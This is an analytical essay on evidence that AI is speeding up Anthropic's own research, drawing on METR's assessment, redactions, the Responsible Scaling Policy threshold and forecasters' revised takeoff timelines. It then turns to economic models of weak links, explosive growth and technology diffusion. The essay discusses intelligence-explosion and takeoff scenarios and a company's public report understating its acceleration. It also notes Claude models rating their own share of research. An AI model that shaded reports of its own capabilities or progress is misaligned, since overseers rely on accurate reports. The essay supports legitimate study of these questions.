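The result depends partly on unreleased models. On Anthropic's index, the old trend was a gain of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, about five months ahead of schedule, but the next public model, Opus 4.7, landed almost exactly on it. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could therefore see a single step at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. The newest internal models make that reading hard to defend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic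 using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Adding recent internal models also raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. These are few models on which to base a trend, and a disappointing Model 5 could lower the estimate again.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute was growing before October 2025 and has kept growing since, but its growth has not sped up enough to explain a doubled pace. This is probably METR's firmest finding about causes, because Anthropic records its training compute and METR saw the records.

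It is much harder to establish how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR guesses about 80 percent, with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, then 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. At the ends of METR's range, the same share gives 1.24 and 2.6. Under the square-root formula, a pace of 1.7 would require each researcher to get nearly three times as much done, which is close to the estimate from the code figures. Both numbers are rough, so the agreement may be luck.

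METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and there is precedent for that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For takeoff, how much of the acceleration came from each cause matters more than the total, because AI doing more of the research could lead to further acceleration, while the gain from one good idea may not be repeated.

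Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, people who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and a gain in one person's productivity does not mean an equal gain for the company. The interviews were more informative about how AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It mainly assists people and makes few contributions entirely on its own, although METR saw some signs that this would soon change.

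METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute and data, and found no significant ones that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. If that is right, it counts against the theory that a shortage of chips for experiments would stop a software explosion early. But METR says it isn't confident in this assessment, which changed several times as it received more detailed information. Showing that progress can continue for a year is also a much weaker result than showing that it would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

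METR says it could be wrong in either direction. Its index is weighted towards tasks with answers that software can check, so the gain on messier work may be smaller. But some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model mattered in practice.

### A verdict with most of the evidence missing

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should on a question this important.

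Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

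A company choosing what the public may read while it prepares to sell shares is an obvious worry. In the only case where outsiders can compare a public statement with a private one, Anthropic seems to have played down the acceleration. Its August 2026 Risk Report said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for such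 work, though AI companies do give it access to their models.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The policy uses the term "dramatically accelerated progress" for when ability advances twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has, based on the public version of the findings (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more cautious. It agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried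 a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic also tracks the share of its research that Claude "leads", with people supervising. The company put that share at under 1 percent in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. Its own models did the rating, which is a serious weakness. Even an accurate share would not measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

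Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. A share that starts near zero and cannot pass 100 percent usually follows an S-curve, and six months of data from the lower end of the curve are weak evidence of how long the last tasks will take.

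According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time on the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company has audited these numbers. The 52-fold speedup is also easy to misread, because engineers at an AI company have been tuning its real training code for years, which presumably leaves much less room for improvement than in a test exercise.

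OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. People had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. These agents are useful, but they are far from the fully automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028.

### Reasons for doubt

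In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, while benchmark scores were climbing quickly. He was writing two months before METR published and could not take Anthropic's unreleased models into account. Those models weaken the case that nothing has changed, but they don't counter his point about real research. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and METR says it is less sure about broader ones.

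The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argue that each unit of AI progress is becoming more expensive. If a company doubles its pace by spending four times as much, each step forward costs twice what it did. METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle whether this is happening, because compute was already growing fast and companies can also spend more on staff, experiments and running AI agents. The objection is a serious one for takeoff but not decisive, because better AI may offset the rising cost. Still, rising costs mean that today's pace depends on budgets that cannot grow this fast forever.

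*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and his co-authors, sets out the inputs that could run short. They judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. The pace of research could still have doubled, because AI companies have been adding hardware and staff. If returns are below one, AI assistance would still give research a large boost that later fades, and the first year would look much like the first year of an explosion.

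### How forecasters reacted

METR's report led several forecasters to revise their estimates substantially. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published new estimates within weeks, which Mowshowitz summarises in a later post on thezvi. Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that could take over AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. The group's forecasters put the chance of an AI that could do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. All of these estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows down. The group calculates that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had thought acceleration like the past year's only about 4 percent likely. The group also had other evidence, but it names METR's report as the largest single influence.

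Christiano's 2018 essay made the best-known case for a slow takeoff. But in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Patel has also revised his own expectations.

Cotra gives the most dramatic extrapolation, superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that condition. In the example, two years' worth of progress at the old rate was enough to double the pace. If every further two years' worth doubles it again, the next doubling takes one year from October 2026, the one after that takes six months, then three, and the pace becomes infinite by October 2028. If each doubling instead takes twice as much progress as the last, every further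 doubling takes two years, and AI research would run at four times its old pace in late 2028 and eight times in late 2030. Both cases fit the single doubling that METR observed.

Mowshowitz changed his view only a little, because he had already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their pace. Anyone who had read the September system card already had an estimate of at least 1.5, and METR's figure is only modestly higher. He reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the figure was bigger news to them. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below half, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

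Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Part of the answer may be that METR's estimate relies on models that Anthropic had not released, so customers were not yet paying for them.

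## Why a few slow tasks can hold back a whole economy

AI research can speed up a great deal before anyone outside the AI companies produces much more. If AI drew up the plans for every new house instantly and for free, houses would get a little cheaper, but builders would still take just as long to lay the bricks. Plans and bricklaying are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. The slower of the two, which economists call a weak link, limits how many houses get built.

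The argument is also called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, whose research equation is used in models of AI progress. Jones treats the accident as the classic illustration of the argument. A shortage of experiments may hold back AI research in the same way, but Jones applies the idea to everything an economy produces.

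### Half of all tasks for free

Imagine an economy with 100 equally important tasks, each done by one worker who produces one unit. Let the elasticity of substitution between tasks be 0.5. Total output is then the harmonic mean of what the tasks produce:

Y = 1/(average of 1/yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the output of task i. At the start every yᵢ is 1, so Y is 1.

Now suppose AI does 50 of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts. For those tasks 1/yᵢ is zero, and for the others it is still 1, so the average is ½ and output doubles. Improving AI at those 50 tasks can't raise output further. If the 50 displaced workers move to the other tasks, each remaining task has two workers and produces two units. The average falls to ¼, and output quadruples. If AI does 90 tasks this way and no workers move, output can rise at most tenfold.

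More generally, if a share β of tasks is free and the elasticity is σ, output can rise by at most

(1 − β)^(−σ/(1−σ)) if nobody moves, and

(1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)) if all the displaced workers move.

The second formula is the same ceiling that Tadepalli uses for AI research.

| Share of tasks that are free | Elasticity 0.5, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, nobody moves | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
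|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| **90%** | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| **95%** | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |
| **99%** | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |
| **100%** | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The last few percent of tasks matter so much because the limit on output depends on the share of tasks not yet automated. With an elasticity of 0.5, and if no workers move between tasks, each halving of that share doubles the limit. Going from 98 to 99 percent automation therefore raises the limit by the same factor as automating the first half of the economy did. If AI can do 95 percent of all tasks, output can grow at most 20-fold, and removing the limit would require automating the other 5 percent too.

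Real economies would fall somewhere between the columns. A programmer can retrain as an electrician, but not quickly. Firms can also redesign a product so it needs less of the slow task, as when a factory makes whole walls and builders only bolt them together. That raises the elasticity, which has a large effect on the results in the table.

### Why the fastest sectors shrink

Suppose that AI makes half of the tasks ten times as productive and no workers switch tasks. Output rises 1.8-fold, most of the way to the twofold limit it would reach if those tasks were free. The improved tasks' share of spending falls from half to 9 percent, because their prices fall much faster than people buy more of them. Another tenfold improvement in the same tasks raises total output by only 9 percent.

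This is Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described with William Bowen in the 1960s. Their example was the performing arts. A string quartet still takes four players half an hour to perform, as it did in Beethoven's day, but the players' wages have to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere. Live music therefore becomes more expensive compared with factory goods, and as a country gets richer, more of its spending goes to industries that have not become more productive.

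Computers have followed this pattern. According to Jones, the computer on an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing at about 2 percent a year. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti found that the share of American business income paid to the owners of computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

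That is good evidence that cheap computing did not replace much of what people do. It is weaker evidence about AI, which could take over new tasks as well as make old ones cheaper. Jones and Tonetti find that taking over new tasks has been the main source of growth. They estimate that if American firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but never used them for any new task, 87 percent of productivity growth since then would not have happened.

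### How quickly would machines have to take over?

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published one of the first models of AI built on weak links. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, people and machines in the model never get better at any given task, and machines take over more tasks at a pace the modellers choose. Bottlenecks may keep growth modest, but growth can explode if AI fully automates both ordinary production and research.

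An equation from Jones and Tonetti shows what pace would be needed. If labour's share of income stays constant and people don't get better at their remaining tasks, output per person grows at

g = x/(1 − σ),

where x is the rate at which machines take over the tasks that people still do. The table applies this to the doubling times in Christiano's test, for a constant population.

| Output doubles every | Remaining tasks automated each year, elasticity 0.5 | Remaining tasks automated each year, elasticity 0.3 |
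|---|---|---|
| **25 years, as now** | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| **4 years** | 8% | 11% |
| **1 year** | 29% | 38% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. With their elasticity of 0.3, a four-year doubling would require automation at nearly seven times that pace, and a one-year doubling at more than twenty times. Neither is impossible, but AI would have to take over new kinds of work that quickly year after year, and a burst of automation limited to office work would not be enough.

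### Models in which growth stays modest

Jones and Tonetti add feedback to this picture. In their model, automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research makes machines better at more tasks. They run it with two sets of numbers:

| | AI continues past automation | AI makes all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| **How much faster machines improve than people, per year** | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
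| **Growth in income per person** | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| **Outcome** | income in 2060 is 13% above the old trend | income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth explodes if the strength of the feedback is above one. It is 0.95 in the first case and 2.06 in the second. At 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, enough to double output every four years, but weak links make the rise extremely slow. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth ultimately falls back to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. In the first case, though, growth follows the same path in all of these futures for about 75 years, so nobody could tell until then which one they were in.

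These results depend on the low elasticity and the rate at which machines improve. Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Their estimate of how much has been automated is less reliable. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share machines did in each year, an approach they themselves call heroic. If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the estimated lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

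The dates in the fast case also need care, because that simulation starts in 2020 with incomes growing at 4.2 percent, which did not happen. It is better read as an estimate that an explosion would take about forty years once machines everywhere started improving as fast as computers have.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of AI doing a fixed group of tasks for free. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did all cognitive work, worth about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, rise by half with 0.5, and more than triple with 0.75. Jones and Tonetti assume the displaced workers stay idle, so these figures understate the long-run gain.

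The economist Daron Acemoglu gets a still lower number with a simpler method. He multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the average cost saving on that work. For example, if AI affects 5 percent of all work within ten years and makes it 15 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.75 percent over the decade. His own estimate is only about 0.07 percentage points a year, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points a year with a similar calculation.

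Acemoglu's result assumes that AI's abilities stay roughly where they are. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that the low estimates consider only recent models, at about the level of GPT-4. His figure may turn out to be a fairly accurate forecast of what 2023's technology would do by the early 2030s, but it is of little use for predicting takeoff.

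The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion article from October 2026, argues that AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, but that total output would rise by only 20 percent because these sectors make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies. If the elasticity of substitution between these sectors and the rest of the economy were 0.5, the rise would be smaller, about 11 percent if nobody changed jobs and 13 percent if workers moved. The calculation assumes that AI does little for care, construction and hospitality, which capable robots would change.

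Slow growth would not necessarily mean that AI was safe. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, since one broken link can disable a whole chain. For example, an AI that could attack the financial system would be dangerous even if it were good at nothing else.

### Models in which growth explodes

Other economists use much the same equations and get explosive growth, usually meaning around 30 percent a year. They assume that AI and robots eventually do everything, so the size of the workforce no longer depends on the number of people. An economy might double its number of robots in a year, which it can't do with human workers.

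Suppose a fully automated factory worth $1 billion makes $500 million of goods a year. If its owners spend half of that on more automated factories, and 5 percent of the equipment wears out annually, the stock of factories grows by 20 percent a year. If each factory instead makes goods equal to its own value every year, the stock grows by 45 percent a year, and neither rate requires any scientific progress.

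Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automating research, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research alone would speed up growth but might not be enough for an economic takeoff. Robots that can build and repair other robots may therefore matter more for takeoff than AI that can write excellent research papers.

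Jones and Tonetti also list work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and by Epoch AI, among the studies that highlight the possibility of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument depends on AI being able to substitute for human workers across nearly the whole economy. In Epoch AI's GATE model, the share of automated tasks depends on computing power, so explosive growth requires that adding computing power keeps making more tasks automatable until all of them are.

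Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, instead consider research in several sectors at once. In one feedback loop, better software helps engineers design better chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and general technological progress helps both. A second loop runs through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

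Suppose that each doubling of technology in either software or hardware leads to research that adds 0.7 of a doubling in the same sector and 0.4 in the other. Progress in each sector alone would slow down, since 0.7 is below one, but the links between the sectors raise the total to 1.1, so progress accelerates.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. This is the most direct challenge to the idea that nearly everything must be automated before growth takes off. They say that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances fast enough. The result depends mostly on that condition, because Jones and Tonetti's slow results come from automation that doesn't meet it. The six-year figure comes from what Davidson and colleagues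 call a simple simulation, so it shows that a short path exists in the model but not how likely that path is.

The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts much of Jones's framework but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Both sides agree that growth can explode once machines do everything, but they disagree about how long the last weak links will remain and how much they will slow growth until then.

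### Cowen's case for a slow takeoff

Cowen argues from the cost disease rather than from a model, and he doubts that the standard models describe AI well. Slow, inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises already make up much of the American economy, and he expects their share to grow as AI makes everything else cheaper. He thinks sitting in on a university faculty senate meeting would show an AI enthusiast how slow these sectors are.

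Cowen's second argument is that people will limit the results wherever they work with AI. In basketball, opponents can keep passing to whichever player the worst defender is guarding, so that defender can determine how good the whole defence is. Cowen thinks humans will soon be the worst defender in most settings where AI is strong. Better AI would help somewhat, but most of its extra intelligence would be wasted.

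He supports this by pointing out that IQ and wages are only modestly linked. If smarter people earn only a little more, he reasons, adding intelligence to the economy should not raise productivity dramatically. He also notes that American growth has stayed close to 2 percent a year through enormous technological change, and that market prices do not imply a very rapid transformation.

The argument from wages is the weakest of these. Wages show what one slightly cleverer person adds to a workplace full of people, but AI could also supply far more workers, and faster ones. Even if a higher IQ added nothing, a billion more workers of average ability would greatly increase output. Cowen expects the objection that superhuman intelligence might be different, but he answers it with the weak-link argument, so the IQ evidence adds little support of its own.

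The basketball argument is stronger, but it applies only while a human does part of the work. If an AI can run a whole process, from taking the order to checking the result, no human weak link remains. Such processes are probably rare today outside software. So whether firms would build new operations around AI, instead of adding it to old ones, matters more than how clever the AI is.

The long record of 2 percent growth is a good reason for caution, but it comes from an economy at the technological frontier, where people had to invent each new step. China's economy grew by roughly 10 percent a year for three decades after 1980, despite plenty of bureaucracy and slow sectors, largely by adopting technology that others had invented. This shows that a large society can build and reorganise that quickly when it already knows what to build, and AI might supply that knowledge faster than people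 ever have.

Market evidence is harder to interpret now than when Cowen wrote in February 2025. The Korea Times puts spending on the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion, so investors clearly expect large profits. But as Delo's *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva* points out, chip and model suppliers' revenue shows how much customers will pay for the technology, not how much more the whole economy can produce with it. Even Cowen's half a percentage point of extra growth would be worth trillions of dollars.

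### Experiments, concrete, power and robots

Some work is slow for physical reasons. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, according to the summary of a large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. But few of these construction times are fixed.

| | What money or better planning can shorten | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
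| **Experiments** | The number of rounds, and the wait for equipment | The time a process itself takes, such as five years to measure five-year survival |
| **Construction** | Waiting for parts, crews and decisions; work done in sequence that could run side by side | A few steps, such as the time concrete needs to harden |
| **Energy** | The choice between quick sources, such as solar panels, and slow ones, such as nuclear plants | The minimum energy that each physical process needs |
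| **Robots** | The time a factory needs to produce its own value in new robots and factories | Little in principle, though mining and shipping take time |

Cargo ships built in the Second World War show how far construction times can fall. The first of America's Liberty ships took about eight months to build. By 1943, with more shipyards, prefabricated sections and practice, the average was about six weeks. The engineering was ordinary, but the government was willing to pay for speed. An AI that planned every site perfectly might achieve something similar in peacetime, if someone supplied the workers and materials.

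A series of experiments is harder to shorten when each one depends on the last. A project that needs five rounds of two-year tests takes ten years. If AI predicts results well enough to skip three rounds, the project takes four years, but it can't take less than two. Running a hundred tests at once helps only if researchers know in advance which hundred to run.

Even a fixed delay differs from a weak link, because it postpones growth once rather than keeping it low. Suppose every new drug needs a two-year trial and hospitals can run any number of trials at once. If AI produces ten times as many good drugs, patients still wait two years for the first of them, but after that ten times as many arrive every year. Growth stays low only if capacity is also fixed, for example because there are too few patients, laboratories or, as Cowen says of American drug approval, reviewers.

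Energy is mainly a problem of capacity. If AI used 1 percent of the world's electricity and its use doubled every year, it would need all of today's supply in less than seven years. More efficient chips would delay this, and new power stations would raise the limit, but the number of power stations rarely doubles within a year. If AI's energy use kept growing at that rate, the pace of construction would limit it quite soon.

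For robots, the doubling time matters most. Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, which is ten years if each takes a year but only two and a half if each takes three months. The early doublings are likely to be the slowest because they depend on human workers and existing factories. This makes it more likely that AI's abilities will get years ahead of the physical economy, which will then grow much faster once robots do most of the building.

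### What economists and AI experts forecast

Published forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. A table in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes Goldman Sachs's March 2023 forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's forecast of 2.8 points two months later. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives a range of 0.1 to 30 points over the next decade. It contrasts Acemoglu's gain of 0.71 percent over ten years with Korinek's 18 percent every year, which is close to Christiano's four-year doubling.

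O'Neill and colleagues attribute the disagreement about growth between AI researchers and economists mostly to different expectations of what AI will become. AI researchers assume that AGI will arrive, while most economists do not. If that were the whole explanation, the two groups should agree on growth when they assume the same AI capabilities.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and their co-authors surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, according to beSpacific's reprint of the institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The working paper of the same title reports that when respondents weren't asked to assume any particular AI progress, the median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies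 and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run.

In the survey's next scenario, AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14 percent chance. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts expected annual growth in that case to be 3.5 percent by 2050, compared with 2.4 percent in 2025. They also expected 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force by then, which means about 10 million fewer jobs, and the richest tenth to hold 80 percent of all wealth, the highest share since 1939.

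So even people who assumed very capable AI expected less than a fifth of the growth needed for the economy to double in four years. Different expectations about AI can't fully explain the gap in published forecasts, because many of these respondents doubted that even capable AI would produce explosive growth. Their answer makes sense if weak links remain, since AI in the survey's scenario surpasses people at many tasks but not all. It would be much harder to defend if machines could do everything.

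Median forecasts also hide disagreement about the chance of explosive growth. Someone who gives it a 20 percent chance and someone who gives it none can both name 2.5 percent as the most likely growth rate. Faster, Please! concludes that the two sides mostly agree when they have to make forecasts, except where the dispute matters most.

The survey closed before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and before the autumn's results in mathematics. Economists might now give rapid AI progress a better chance than 14 percent. That would not mean they had changed their minds about weak links unless they also raised the 3.5 percent they expect if rapid progress happens.

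## How technologies spread, and how fast AI is spreading

Weak links limit what an economy can gain from AI even once everyone uses it, and reaching that point takes time. Economists use the term diffusion for the spread of a working technology from its first users to everyone else, which takes years or decades. AI has reached individuals very quickly. In October 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's people. Firms seem to be adopting AI much more slowly. In early October 2026, 66 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had not used AI in any part of the business in the previous two weeks, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

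### Why adoption follows an S-curve

Suppose firms take up a new tool because they see other firms using it. Let F be the share of firms that have adopted it, and suppose each adopter would win over k others a year if nobody else had the tool yet. As the tool spreads, more of the firms that an adopter could influence already have it, so each adopter wins over only k(1 − F) a year. Multiplying by the share of adopters gives the speed of adoption:

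dF/dt = kF(1 − F).

Adoption is slow at first because there are few firms to copy, and slow at the end because there are few left to persuade. It is fastest at the halfway point, when the share grows by k/4 a year. The solution is the logistic curve,

F = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the date at which half of all firms have adopted.

The curve is easier to work with through the odds, F/(1 − F), which is the number of adopters for each non-adopter. The odds grow exponentially at the rate k. Going from 10 to 90 percent raises them from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase, and the natural logarithm of 81 is 4.4. The time it takes is therefore

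4.4/k.

If adoption follows a logistic curve with growth rate k, going from 10 to 90 percent adoption takes about 4.4/k years. That is 8.8 years if k is 0.5 a year and 22 years if k is 0.2. Going from 1 to 10 percent takes about 2.4/k years before that, or 4.8 and 12 years at the same rates, so a technology can look like a failure for years before it spreads widely.

The logistic equation can't explain how adoption begins, because with no adopters there is nobody to copy. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added people who adopt on their own, for example because of an advertisement:

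dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

Here p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. In studies of past products, mostly household goods, typical values are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. With these values, new adoption peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q), or about 6.2, years, when 46 percent of people have the product. The share is 4 percent after one year, 33 percent after five and 81 percent after ten.

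AI may have an unusually high p, because software companies can add it to programs that people already use. Raising p to 0.10 while keeping q the same brings the peak forward to less than three years. But people can easily ignore an assistant added in a word processor update.

An S-curve can arise without any imitation. Firms differ in how much they would gain from a tool, and each might buy it once the price falls below that gain. If a few firms would gain a great deal, most a moderate amount and a few almost nothing, a steadily falling price brings in a few firms at first, then many, then the few that remain. Adoption figures alone rarely show whether imitation or differing gains explain the curve, but the difference matters for AI. A better model speeds up adoption only a little if firms mainly copy one another, but one much better or cheaper model could bring in many firms at once if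 they are waiting for the tool to become worthwhile.

### Hybrid corn and two centuries of lags

The economist Zvi Griliches found strong evidence that farmers switched to hybrid corn faster where it added more to their profits. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted a logistic curve to the spread of the new seed in each American state. In Iowa, the growth rate k was about 1 a year, so the share of corn land sown with hybrid seed went from 10 to 90 percent in a little over four years. In parts of the South, the spread took about twice as long and levelled off well short of 100 percent.

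Griliches also explained why some states started late. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region's soil and climate, and seed companies began with the largest and densest markets. A farmer in Alabama who was still planting the old corn in 1940 may have done so because nobody had yet sold him a hybrid that suited his land, not because he was cautious or badly informed. A general AI model becomes available almost everywhere on the same day, but somebody still has to adapt it to a hospital's records or a court's procedures, and suppliers will probably start with the customers who pay most.

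Corn is close to the best case for rapid diffusion. A farmer could try the seed on one field, see the result at harvest and plant more the next spring, using the same land and much the same machinery. Few uses of AI are as easy to test or to fit into existing work.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag has shrunk from more than a century for steam and motor ships to about fifteen years for personal computers and mobile phones. Part of this decline could be an illusion, because nobody can yet observe a fifty-year lag for a thirty-year-old technology, but the decline is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

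These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how widely people there use it. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. For AI, the arrival lag has almost vanished, so the useful evidence is about intensity of use. Economists learned most about that from the electric motor.

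### Why electric motors took forty years

The first public power stations opened in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reports that electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that their share took about two more decades to reach half. If the share followed a logistic curve, its growth rate k was about 0.14 a year, and going from 10 to 90 percent would have taken 31 years.

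A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Owners stacked machines on several floors to keep them near the engine, and had to run the whole system even when they needed only a few machines. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors replaced the steam engine with a large one, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

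The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. They could then spread the machines over a single floor in the order materials moved through the factory, bring in more light, and shut down one machine without stopping the others. This often required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had good reason to wait. Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing finally rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for roughly half of that increase.

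Electrification is only one case, and some of its delay came from building power stations and laying cables, while AI uses an internet that already exists. But its main lesson is that a factory could count as fully electric in any survey and still have gained almost nothing, and this doesn't depend on how long the infrastructure took to build.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising can also make a firm look less productive for a while. Imagine a firm with 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. If ten of them spend two years redesigning how the firm works, it makes only 90 units a year until they return to making goods.

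| | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning the firm | Goods made | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| **Years 1 and 2** | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| **Year 3 onwards** | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.20 |

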